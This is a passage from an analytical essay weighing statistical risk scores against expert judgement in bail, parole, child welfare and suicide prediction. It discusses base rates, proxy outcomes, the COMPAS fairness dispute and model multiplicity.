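Some critics worry that people will rely on tools too much, accepting a computer's output and missing errors they had the information to detect. Psychologists call this automation bias. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. But they also cite a study by De-Arteaga and others in which child welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

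Complacency has been measured in some settings, but it does not seem to be the main problem in courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges use risk scores as a shortcut, and the scores' declining use in Virginia suggests the opposite. A tool that is right nearly all the time might produce more complacency than these scores, which users have many reasons to doubt.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after too many false ones. In Douglas County, only 35% of children with the highest possible score, 20, were later removed from home. A caseworker who took every 20 as a prediction of removal would see it fail about two times in three, and might then stop paying attention to high scores, even though they indicate at least seven times the risk of a score below 9. The recordings come from the tool's early days, so they cannot show whether this happens.

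Loss of skill is even harder to detect. Recht's warning that rules can erode expertise is plausible, because a doctor who no longer has to estimate a risk gets less practice at it. But the trials in Wisconsin and Utah could not have revealed this. They randomised cases or defendants, so the same judges decided with the assessment on some files and without it on others. If using it had weakened their judgement, their decisions would have become worse in both groups, and the comparison would have shown no difference. To measure the loss, an institution would have to give the tool to some professionals and withhold it from others for a year or more, then test them all without it.

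How much a loss of skill would matter depends on what the professional still has to do. If a score reliably combines the information about a case, a caseworker can get worse at combining it herself without much harm. It would be more serious if she stopped noticing things, because her observations are what she adds to the score, and she would need them to recognise when the score is wrong.

### Choosing between a binding rule and an advisory score

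An institution that adopts an advisory score should expect much less improvement than in a simulation that assumes everyone follows it. No court trial of an advisory score has produced a fall in crime close to the one Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the score, sentences would have been shorter and incarceration lower, but reoffending slightly higher. These simulations did not correct for selective labels, so the increase in reoffending could be larger.

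Making the score binding would bring any improvement it can offer, along with all its mistakes. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than their social workers did with its help. The estimate is indirect, because the law did not allow them to test the algorithm on its own. It is plausible, though, because their model used past records to predict removal from home and had no information about the new allegation.

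A binding rule therefore makes the most sense where professionals decide from the same records as the rule and have overridden it badly, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did. An advisory score makes more sense where staff routinely learn important things that nobody has recorded. If the decision hardly affects the outcome, as with bail in Dane County, neither arrangement will do much, and the institution would do better to look for an intervention that works.

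An institution that chooses an advisory score also has to decide when staff will see it. If they record their own judgement first, the institution can measure how often the score changes their minds and whether those changes improve decisions. But the Colorado caseworkers, who saw the score last, had already made up their minds and mostly looked for reasons to keep their decision. Showing the score at the start would probably give it more influence, but would leave no independent judgement to compare it with. A court or agency could randomly vary the order for a few months and keep the one that leads to better outcomes.

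## Rare outcomes and changing conditions

If an actuarial rule predicts a very rare outcome, it will be wrong about most of the people it flags. Because the rule relies on past outcomes, it may also no longer apply if conditions have changed since researchers collected the data. These problems, which people who favour discretion often cite, are reasons to trust an expert only if experts do better in the same circumstances.

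### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

Suppose a tool flags 80% of the patients who will attempt suicide in the next year (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who will not (its specificity). A hospital uses it on 10,000 patients, of whom 1% will make an attempt.

| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| Cleared | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |

Only 80 of the 2,060 patients the tool flags go on to attempt suicide, so its positive predictive value is 3.9%. If half of all patients were going to attempt suicide, the same tool's positive predictive value would be 80%.

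The positive likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is the sensitivity divided by the share of unaffected cases that are flagged, here 0.8/0.2 = 4. A flag multiplies the odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 99 become 4 to 99.

The psychologist Albert Rosen used suicide to illustrate the problem in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954). In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than predicting from the base rate alone. The tool above fails this standard because it classifies 8,000 patients correctly, while predicting that nobody will attempt suicide would be correct for 9,900.

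According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its predictive value. Doctors make the same mistake. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes how Eddy asked about 100 physicians to consider a patient whose risk of breast cancer was 1% before a mammogram came back malignant. The test had a sensitivity of 79.2% and a specificity of 90.4%, so the result raised her risk to 7.7%, but most of the physicians put it at around 75%. More recently, *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons also neglected base rates to some degree. An expert who sees a flag and forms her own view of the patient is therefore likely to overestimate a rare risk.

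### What a flag is worth

Meehl and Rosen's standard gives both kinds of error equal weight, which makes little sense when one results in a death and the other in an unnecessary phone call. Suppose the hospital has a follow-up programme that prevents a quarter of the attempts its patients would otherwise make.

| Patients followed up | Number | Attempts prevented | Patients followed up per attempt prevented |
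|---|---|---|---|
| Those flagged | 2,060 | 20 | 103 |
| Those cleared | 7,940 | 5 | 1,588 |

The tool is useful only if preventing an attempt is worth between 103 and 1,588 times the cost of following up one patient. Below that range the hospital should follow up nobody, and above it the hospital should follow up everyone. A phone call may well be cheap enough to offer to every patient. A compulsory hospital stay is expensive and takes away the patient's freedom, so it may not be justified even for those the tool flags.

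### Predicting suicide

*Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) followed 4,800 patients admitted to a veterans' hospital. Many of the items researchers recorded correlated with later suicide, but every attempt to identify which patients would kill themselves failed.

Machine learning, in which a computer searches large sets of records for predictive patterns, renewed hopes of predicting suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and 5% of those who did not. Only 6% of the people flagged died by suicide. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, the corresponding figure was 17%.

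Some of the studies reported much higher figures because they chose people who had harmed themselves and compared them with others who had not. In one Turkish study, 45% of the 218 participants had attempted suicide, and the algorithm was correct for 84% of the people it flagged. In a population where 2.1% harm themselves, the average rate in the studies that followed whole groups, an algorithm with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct for only 12% of the people it flagged.

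Spittal and colleagues calculated how predictive value depends on the population. The table assumes a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the averages they found.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Flagged people who have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
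| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

A hospital deciding whether to discharge someone usually cares about the next few days or weeks. Only 2.1% of patients harm themselves within four weeks of leaving a psychiatric hospital, so a flag would be right less often over that period than in the last two rows of the table.

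Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and are no better than older risk scales. Carter, Milner and colleagues had put the older scales' predictive value for suicide at 5.5% in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*. That figure alone does not show that the algorithms and scales are equally good, because predictive values also depend on how common suicide was in each set of studies. The research is also weak, as Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

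The case against using the algorithms to allocate treatment is less clear than the case against screening. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a test with 95% specificity made follow-up contact cost-effective if its sensitivity was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy if it was at least 36%. The pooled algorithms pass both thresholds, but Spittal and colleagues object that more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves would miss out on treatment. This is a good reason to offer a cheap treatment to everyone. But if a hospital has places for only 5% of its patients, choosing patients at random would reach about 5% of those who will die by suicide, while the algorithm would reach about 45%.

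The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises against using risk tools to predict suicide or to decide who should receive care after self-harm. Its 2022 guideline instead recommends that a mental health professional assess each patient's needs, try to understand with the patient why the self-harm happened, and make sure care follows. In the United States, the Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care, but the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, wants behavioural health services to ask every patient over 12 about suicidal thoughts.

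The English advice is sensible for care that a hospital can offer to everyone. But when there are more patients than beds, whoever decides which patients to admit still has to predict who is in most danger.

### Whether clinicians predict suicide better

The best comparisons come from hospitals in Massachusetts. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, studied 1,818 patients who came to an emergency department with psychiatric problems. Before each patient left, the clinician in charge estimated the chance that the patient would attempt suicide. The patients answered questions on a tablet, and a computer calculated a risk score from their medical records. The table gives the AUC for each source of information.

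| Source | Attempt within one month | Attempt within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The difference in accuracy between clinicians and records is small enough to be due to chance, but the patients' own answers predicted attempts much better over six months. Adding the clinician's assessment to those answers made almost no difference. The comparison is slightly unfair to the clinicians, because the researchers had asked them how likely an attempt was if the patient went untreated. Many patients presumably did get treatment, which may have prevented some of the attempts that the clinicians rightly feared.

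*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises a larger study by Bentley and others that separates how well clinicians notice facts from how well they combine them. At 12 hospitals, 2,577 clinicians completed a structured assessment and then rated each patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers fitted models to the 87 items the clinicians had recorded.

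| Setting | Attempts within 90 days | Clinicians' AUC | Models' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The many ties produced by a four-step rating lower the clinicians' AUC somewhat, but probably not by this much. Like Einhorn's pathologists, the clinicians recorded useful information but combined it badly. The model did better, but because suicide attempts are rare, only 2.2% of the patients it flagged attempted suicide within 180 days, according to Spittal and colleagues' figures for this study.

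Nock and colleagues got a much higher predictive value. Of the 29% of patients whom their model placed at highest risk, 31% made a suicide attempt within a month. Their figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, far below the average of more than 9 for self-harm in Spittal's review. The predictive value was high because 13% of all the patients made an attempt in that month. Nock and colleagues recommend cheap measures such as safety planning for every such patient, and using the model only to decide who should get expensive ones such as admission to hospital.

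Other evidence is less consistent. *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* found that a model predicted suicide risk better than clinicians using a checklist in an Australian health service. But the checklist was mainly meant to document, for legal reasons, that staff had considered the risk, so the clinicians may not have been trying hard to forecast it. In *Suicide and self-harm risk assessment*, Saab, Murphy and colleagues report that some studies favoured clinicians over structured tools, while others found that clinicians could not predict later attempts. They judge the evidence insufficient to support either approach.

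There is no good evidence that expert judgement predicts well where statistical rules do not. A clinician rarely has a patient die by suicide and often never learns what happened to the patients she discharged, so she has little chance to learn to predict suicide.

### Violence

Violence is less rare among people whom courts and hospitals assess for it, and the tools have a higher predictive value. In 2012, Fazel and colleagues reviewed studies of tools for predicting violence and other offending, covering 73 samples and 24,827 people. About a quarter of these people later offended. For tools designed to predict violence, the median positive predictive value was 41%, and a median of 91% of the people classed as low risk did not become violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using such tools alone to decide on detention or release.

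If a court detained everyone flagged by a tool with a predictive value of 41%, 59 in every 100 detainees would not have been violent. This is a strong objection to detaining people merely because a tool flags them, but a weaker objection to using the tool, since unaided judgement predicts violence less accurately and would probably lead the court to detain more harmless people for each violent one. Ogonah and colleagues also found that most later studies of these tools are of poor quality.

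### Moving a rule to a new place

A tool can fail in a new hospital even when the outcome it predicts is fairly common. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a widely used commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 stays at a Michigan hospital. The model's developer had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan the AUC was 0.63. At the usual threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

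Performance can also vary within one organisation. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, tested a model on 77,973 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center as they came in for care. Its AUC was 0.84 across all patients but only 0.63 among psychiatric inpatients. A model can do well across a hospital by ranking people with a history of mental illness above people with broken wrists. On a psychiatric ward nearly everyone has such a history, so it no longer helps distinguish patients.

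A change in the base rate alone can make a rule's probabilities wrong. Suppose a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4 everywhere. In a clinic where 10% of patients harm themselves, a flagged patient has a 31% risk. In a clinic where 2% do, the risk is 7.5%, and staff who rely on the first clinic's figure will overestimate the risk about fourfold. They can correct this if they know their own base rate. If the facts used in the rule predict self-harm differently in the new clinic, the rule's ranking of patients will be wrong too, and staff will need new weights.

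*Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* covered more than 3.7 million patients in five American health systems, and Nock and colleagues take its results as encouraging. But the study's researchers trained a separate model in each system. This shows that other hospitals can use the same method to build their own models, but not whether a model trained in one system would work in another.

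### How rules age

Recht's biggest worry about statistical rules is that they go out of date, because populations change faster than people update the rules. Technology companies retrain their models constantly for this reason. Medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although Recht says they become ineffective within years. The study he cites tracked clinical guideline recommendations rather than risk scores, so it is only indirect evidence of how fast scores decay. Rules presumably decay at different speeds, since the link between a swollen leg and a clot should last longer than the link between a particular drug and crime.

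Changes in record-keeping can make a rule less accurate even if people behave as before. American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnostic codes in 2015, and a model that relied on the old codes would no longer have found them in new records. The definition of the outcome can also change. Nock and colleagues counted suicide attempts that patients reported as well as those in medical records, while Bentley's team counted only emergency visits with a code for attempted suicide. If a hospital moved from the second method to the first, its recorded rate of attempts would rise immediately, and its old model would appear to underestimate patients' risk.

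When an outcome is rare, it is hard to detect that a tool has become less accurate as conditions change. Grove and Meehl recommend tallying a few hundred cases, which works for college grades, but 300 patients with a 1% risk of a suicide attempt would include only about three attempts. Even a clinic with 1,000 such patients a year would have about ten, and an estimate of sensitivity based on ten cases is typically off by about 13 percentage points, so the tool could get much worse before anyone could be sure that it had.

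### People who know the rule

A rule can also lose accuracy because people respond to it. Suppose 20% of prisoners with a job waiting violate parole, compared with 40% of those without one, and the two groups are equally large. The parole board starts giving credit for a letter from an employer. Half of the prisoners without a job then persuade a friend to write one, but this makes them no less likely to violate parole. The violation rate among prisoners with letters rises to 27%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 13.

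A rule based on age or past convictions is harder to game because people cannot change these facts. Patients' own answers are especially easy to manipulate. They were the best predictor in Nock and colleagues' study, but a patient who knows that certain answers will keep him in hospital has a reason to change them. Keeping the rule secret would reduce the problem, but people would lose the predictability that Kaplow values in rules.

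Prisoners can also game discretionary decisions, for example by rehearsing what to say at a hearing. A board member may be harder to prepare for than a rule because the prisoner does not know exactly what she looks for, but that unpredictability is also a source of noise. If prisoners find real jobs to earn the credit, and having work makes them less likely to reoffend, the rule does some good even if it predicts less well.

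### The formula in the expert's head

Grove and Meehl reply that experts have the same problem with new settings. A clinician who moves to another hospital brings a "subjective equation" that she learned from other patients and teachers, and they suggest it may transfer even less well than a written formula. The argument also applies to changes over time, because a psychiatrist may still rely on impressions from patients she saw 20 years ago.

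The argument is plausible, but Grove and Meehl cite no direct test of it. A good test would follow clinicians who change hospitals, or who stay in one while its patients change, and compare their loss of accuracy with a formula's. Bentley's results are only suggestive. The clinicians' AUC was 0.17 lower in emergency departments than in outpatient clinics, and the models' was 0.11 lower. But different clinicians judged different patients in the two settings, so the gap may have nothing to do with clinicians applying old habits in a new place.

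Grove and Meehl also say that if the best weights differ considerably between two populations, equal weights will usually do better than weights borrowed from the other population. In the earlier example with two cues, equal weights did better than the best weights swapped between the cues. If no borrowed rule works, they suggest that local experts pool their opinions to make a new one. This requires no record of past outcomes, which helps greatly when the outcome is rare, but the new rule will include any mistakes the experts share.

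Recht points out that if new cases are completely unlike past ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict them reliably. Most changes are less drastic, and people may notice them before they show up in the statistics. If a hospital closes its follow-up clinic, a psychiatrist can see that its past suicide rates may now understate the risk, while a model fitted to those rates will keep making the same predictions. But she may still not know which of her patients are now in danger, so her knowledge is a better reason to revise the model for everyone than to override it for one patient.

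## Aims a score does not measure, fairness and the individual case

Some objections to a rule would apply even if it predicted better than every expert. The outcome it predicts may not be what the institution cares about, and its mistakes may fall more heavily on one group than on another. People may also feel that a score, however accurate, is the wrong way to decide what happens to them.

### Poor stand-ins for the aim

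A rule built from past cases needs a criterion that someone has recorded, and often nobody has recorded what the institution really wants to know. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, compare the purposes of eight tools with the outcomes they predict. These are four of them:

| Tool | What users want to know | What the tool predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | Risk before trial | A new arrest within two years, or a missed court date |
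| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child protection) | Maltreatment | Foster care or repeated referrals within two years |
| Navigate (universities) | Dropping out | Varies, for example enrolment until the next autumn |
| ImpactPro (health care) | Medical need | Health care costs |

Arrests are an unreliable measure of crime because they depend on the police as well as on offenders. Suppose 30% of the men released in each of two districts commit a new crime, but the police catch half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are then 15% and 7.5%. A rule that predicted arrests accurately would assign men in the first district twice the risk, although they are no more likely to offend.

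RisCanvi, a tool that has scored prisoners in Catalonia since 2009, uses a stricter criterion. It predicts whether someone will return to prison under a new sentence within five years. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) explains that even this criterion needs care. Courts are slow, so some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first term, and it would be wrong to count them as reoffenders.

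The best-documented case of a poor stand-in comes from American health care. Health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and a commercial algorithm helps choose them. At one academic hospital, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, compared 6,079 Black patients there with 43,539 white patients. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

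The algorithm predicted costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged 1.9 active illnesses and $8,442 in yearly costs, compared with 1.2 illnesses and $7,540 for white patients. This works out to roughly $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits, which suggests they had more trouble getting ordinary care.

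To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' referrals seem to have done little to correct the shortfall, since only 18.2% of the patients in the actual programme were Black.

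The remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of chronic conditions. This version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that health care still needs such tools, but that developers should audit them before using them on patients.

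Sometimes no recorded outcome closely matches the aim of a decision. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes gives the example of a graduate department that might hope to predict applicants' "professional self-actualization" 20 years later. He suggests a simple weighted sum of test scores, grades and recommendation letters, the method Hammond and Adelman used to evaluate bullets for the Denver police. This sum may serve the department's aim better than a rule fitted precisely to first-year grades, although the department will not know how well the sum works.

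Critics also told Dawes that experts might do better at predicting such distant outcomes. He answered that everyone predicts the distant future less accurately, so experts could overtake formulas only if their accuracy declined more slowly, and that nobody had given him a reason to expect this. He is right about prediction, but an expert who knows that costs understate need can at least allow for it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that, before a tool is built, institutions ask whether it measures the right thing.

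### Apparent mistakes that serve another aim

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may consider deterrence and retribution as well as risk, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may instead reflect those other aims.

Suppose a judge detains 20 of 100 defendants, and a rule based on a score would also detain 20, including 15 of the same people. The other five people the rule would detain are single parents, each with a 50% risk of misconduct. The judge releases them and instead detains five people without children, each with a 30% risk. On average, her choice leads to one more case of misconduct. That makes it a worse choice if only misconduct matters, but she may have accepted the extra case to keep five families together. Economists use the term omitted-payoff bias for the error that arises when researchers' measure of a decision leaves out something the decision-maker values.

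Researchers can test in several ways whether experts depart from a score because they have aims it does not measure. They can study a decision for which the law allows only one aim, as Angelova and colleagues did with bail. They can repeat the analysis with other outcomes, such as violent crime alone, or workers' output as well as how long they stay in the job. They can also check whether the departures serve the supposed aim. For example, a judge who wants to protect families should release parents more often than other defendants with the same score.

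Some departures from a statistical rule are hard to justify by any legitimate aim. After a violent case, for example, the worse bail judges detained more unrelated low-risk defendants. The Virginia judges' leniency towards young offenders is easier to defend. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many people think it also makes an offender less blameworthy. In medicine, a doctor who departs from a guideline may be respecting the wishes of a patient who fears the side effects more than the disease. Medical records rarely show this, so researchers would have to ask patients.

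No test can rule out every possible aim, but an aim that someone can state can usually be written into a rule. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, the priority list was a mechanical rule based only partly on prediction. Older people had priority because age predicts death from the disease. Health workers also came early, partly because they were at high risk and partly, as Wang and colleagues point out, as a just reward for the danger they had already faced.

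### The COMPAS dispute

The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Its article *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the scores were wrong about black and white defendants equally often, but in different ways. The figures below count both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

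| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rated higher risk, among those with no new charge | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share rated lower risk, among those with a new charge | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share with a new charge, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Share with a new charge, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. A black defendant who did not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a similar white defendant to have received a higher-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, relied on figures like those in the third row and replied that a given score meant about the same chance of a new offence for both races, so the scores were calibrated and treated equal risks equally.

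Angwin and colleagues also found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and gender. This does not settle the dispute, because COMPAS uses many other facts, some of which may both differ by race and predict new charges. Whether a court should count such facts against anyone is a separate question.

### Why the two standards conflict

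Both sides had their figures right, and an invented example shows how this can happen. A score sorts defendants into a group with a 60% risk of a new arrest and a group with a 20% risk. These risks are correct for two populations, A and B, of 100 people each. In A, 50 people will be arrested again, and in B, 30 will.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (60% risk) | 75 people, 45 with a new arrest | 25 people, 15 with a new arrest |
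| Not flagged (20% risk) | 25 people, 5 with a new arrest | 75 people, 15 with a new arrest |
| False positive rate (share flagged among those with no new arrest) | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| False negative rate (share not flagged among those with a new arrest) | 5 of 50, or 10% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, yet harmless people in A are four times as likely to be flagged. This happens because more people in A belong to the 60% group, and 40% of that group are harmless.

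The general result takes only a few steps. Let p be the base rate, s the share of future arrestees whom the score flags, and v the share of flagged people who go on to have a new arrest. In a population of N people, the score correctly flags psN of them. These are a fraction v of everyone flagged, so it wrongly flags psN(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

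false positive rate = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

Suppose a score flags people who are likely to be arrested, and two groups have different base rates of arrest. If the same share of flagged people in each group are later arrested, and the score flags the same share of each group's future arrestees, the groups' false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a score whose flags are never wrong and one that flags no future arrestee. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a related result for scores with many levels.

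A court could equalise the false positive rates in the example by releasing 57 of the 75 flagged people in A at random. About 34 of them would be arrested again, and the court would still be holding people in B with the same risk. Calibration therefore seems the more useful standard for a judge who has to act on an individual's risk. But the score is calibrated to arrests, so if the police arrest black offenders more readily, it can satisfy Northpointe's standard and still overstate black defendants' risk of offending.

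Some existing gaps may be avoidable despite this conflict. Singh and Castillo searched for accurate scoring rules with small gaps between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. On people released in 2019, the largest gap in either error rate was about 5 percentage points. But when groups reoffend at different rates, equal error rates make the same flag correspond to different risks. In their full data, half of prisoners under 30 reoffended, compared with 36% of older ones. If a rule wrongly flagged 28% of non-reoffenders and missed 31% of reoffenders in both age groups, 71% of flagged younger prisoners would reoffend, compared with 58% of flagged older ones.

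Wang and colleagues think that any system that considers people's present differences, but not how those differences arose, will be unjust, and that statistical measures of fairness detect only the symptoms. For example, a court might do more good by helping defendants get to their hearings than by adjusting its error rates. That is a good reason to help them, but the court must still decide whom to detain.

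### Disparities when people decide

The formula applies to any yes-or-no prediction, including a judge's. If a judge identifies the same share of future arrestees in both groups, and her predictions of arrest are right equally often for both, she must wrongly suspect a larger share of the harmless people in the group with the higher base rate. She may escape public criticism only because nobody has recorded her predictions. A study by Dressel and Farid, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that people with little or no experience of criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and that COMPAS was no fairer than they were.

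Discretion can also add disparities. Kentucky's 2011 reform recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could override the recommendation. The economist Alex Albright found that judges did this more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Megan Stevenson studied the same reform and found that risk assessment had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends. The studies measured different outcomes, since a defendant who has to pay bail may still be released, but neither suggests that judges used their discretion to correct an unfair score.

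In a simulation for New York, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce crime and racial disparities in jail at the same time. A simulation is weaker evidence than a field trial, and the result may not hold in other cities. Still, the comparison that matters to a defendant is between the algorithm and the judges he would otherwise face, and the algorithm can be fairer even if its scores have a known disparity.

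A rule also makes a disparity easier to find and correct. Obermeyer's team could compare thousands of scores with patients' illnesses and then change what the algorithm predicted. A hospital that found the same bias in 200 doctors would have to change each doctor's habits. But a biased rule repeats its bias wherever it is used, and Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

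### A decision on one's own case

A prisoner may accept that a score is accurate and fair between groups but still say that the parole board owes him a decision about him as an individual. He wants to know the reasons, correct any mistakes and appeal to someone who can change the result.

Wang and colleagues imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk. Teenagers who fail cannot find out why, so they cannot appeal effectively, and families cannot plan for when their children will drive. The minimum age was a cruder generalisation because it treated all 15-year-olds alike, but everyone knew it in advance and would eventually reach it. People may therefore object less to generalisation itself than to generalisations they can neither see nor do anything about.

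In 2013, the Dutch authorities introduced an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. It led them to wrongly accuse 30,000 parents and left families with huge debts. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data, but the parents had no way to challenge them. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

The usual reply is that human decisions also generalise, but less openly. A board member who refuses parole because a man seemed insincere is relying on a belief about how men who seem insincere behave. The prisoner cannot inspect or test that belief, but with a published points scale he could see which facts raised his score and show, for example, that one of the convictions belongs to someone else. The demand for reasons therefore counts against both secret scores and unexplained discretion. It is a strong objection to COMPAS, because Wang and colleagues report that even experts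 cannot properly understand its models and that defendants cannot challenge the information it uses.

Publishing a scale still does not resolve the objection of a man who accepts the facts but says he is unlike others with his score. Only someone with discretion can consider that claim, and most of the evidence on overrides suggests that they will often misjudge it. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, so RisCanvi only advises prison staff.

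That right is worth little if the human decision does not replace the score. Singh and Castillo cite reports from Catalonia that staff lowered a prisoner's high RisCanvi rating and justified the change, but prosecutors still quoted the original score when they opposed his parole.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two equally good models may give the same prisoner different ratings, even when the prisoner's file is perfectly accurate. Singh and Castillo built 78 simple scoring rules for Catalan prisoners. The rules had similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups on past cases, but gave quite different weights to the same facts. The researchers then applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019.

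All 78 rules agreed about nearly 70% of these people. Most of the other 560 or so were close to the cut-off. Two rules picked at random disagreed 9% of the time across everyone, and about 30% of the time within this smaller group. A 30% rate is what we would see if, for each person in the group, 64 rules gave one answer and 14 the other.

The rules seem to agree with each other more often than the magistrates in Harris County did. Two magistrates there reached the same result in similar cases only 55% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the magistrates saw similar cases and the rules scored identical ones. Disagreement between rules makes it hard to tell someone near the cut-off that the score is their true risk, but it is not a reason to prefer discretion.

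Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 rules assigns him, so that he counts as high risk only if all the rules agree. They appeal to the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The table converts their results into numbers per 1,000 people released, of whom about 290 reoffended.

| Method | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
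|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 37 | 244 |
| One new scoring rule (average) | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest score from the 78 rules | 197 | 90 |

Compared with a single new rule, the policy wrongly flags 108 fewer people but misses 41 more reoffenders. A court might well accept that exchange for a punitive decision, but it should recognise that this is a choice about values. Raising the cut-off of a single rule might have much the same effect. The policy's results also depend on how many rules the researchers find, because each extra rule can lower a person's score but never raise it. One advantage over averaging the rules is that staff can still point to a single simple rule behind each prisoner's score.

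### Wang and Dawes on explicit rules

Wang and colleagues combine many of these objections in an argument against what they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts a person's future and an institution acts on the prediction. Developers justify these tools as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues examined eight of them for seven flaws, including poor stand-ins for the outcome of interest, changed conditions, unequal errors and no way to appeal, and found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every tool. They argue that the flaws come from the method itself. For example, a proper appeals process takes staff time, which reduces the promised savings.

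They conclude that such a tool should count as illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise, and they give 27 questions for the developer to answer. Their strongest point is that choosing to predict arrests or costs is a political decision about whose interests count, but it looks like a technical step, so the public never gets to debate it. Anyone could understand the categories in the vaccine list and argue about them.

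This is a good case for making developers prove their claims, especially when a government is deciding whom to lock up, but not for returning to unaided judgement. Judges also learn from arrests, face changing conditions and cannot foresee impulsive crimes. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed tool might be legitimate if every alternative were worse. The replacements they suggest include simple formulas and fixed categories, which are both mechanical rules.

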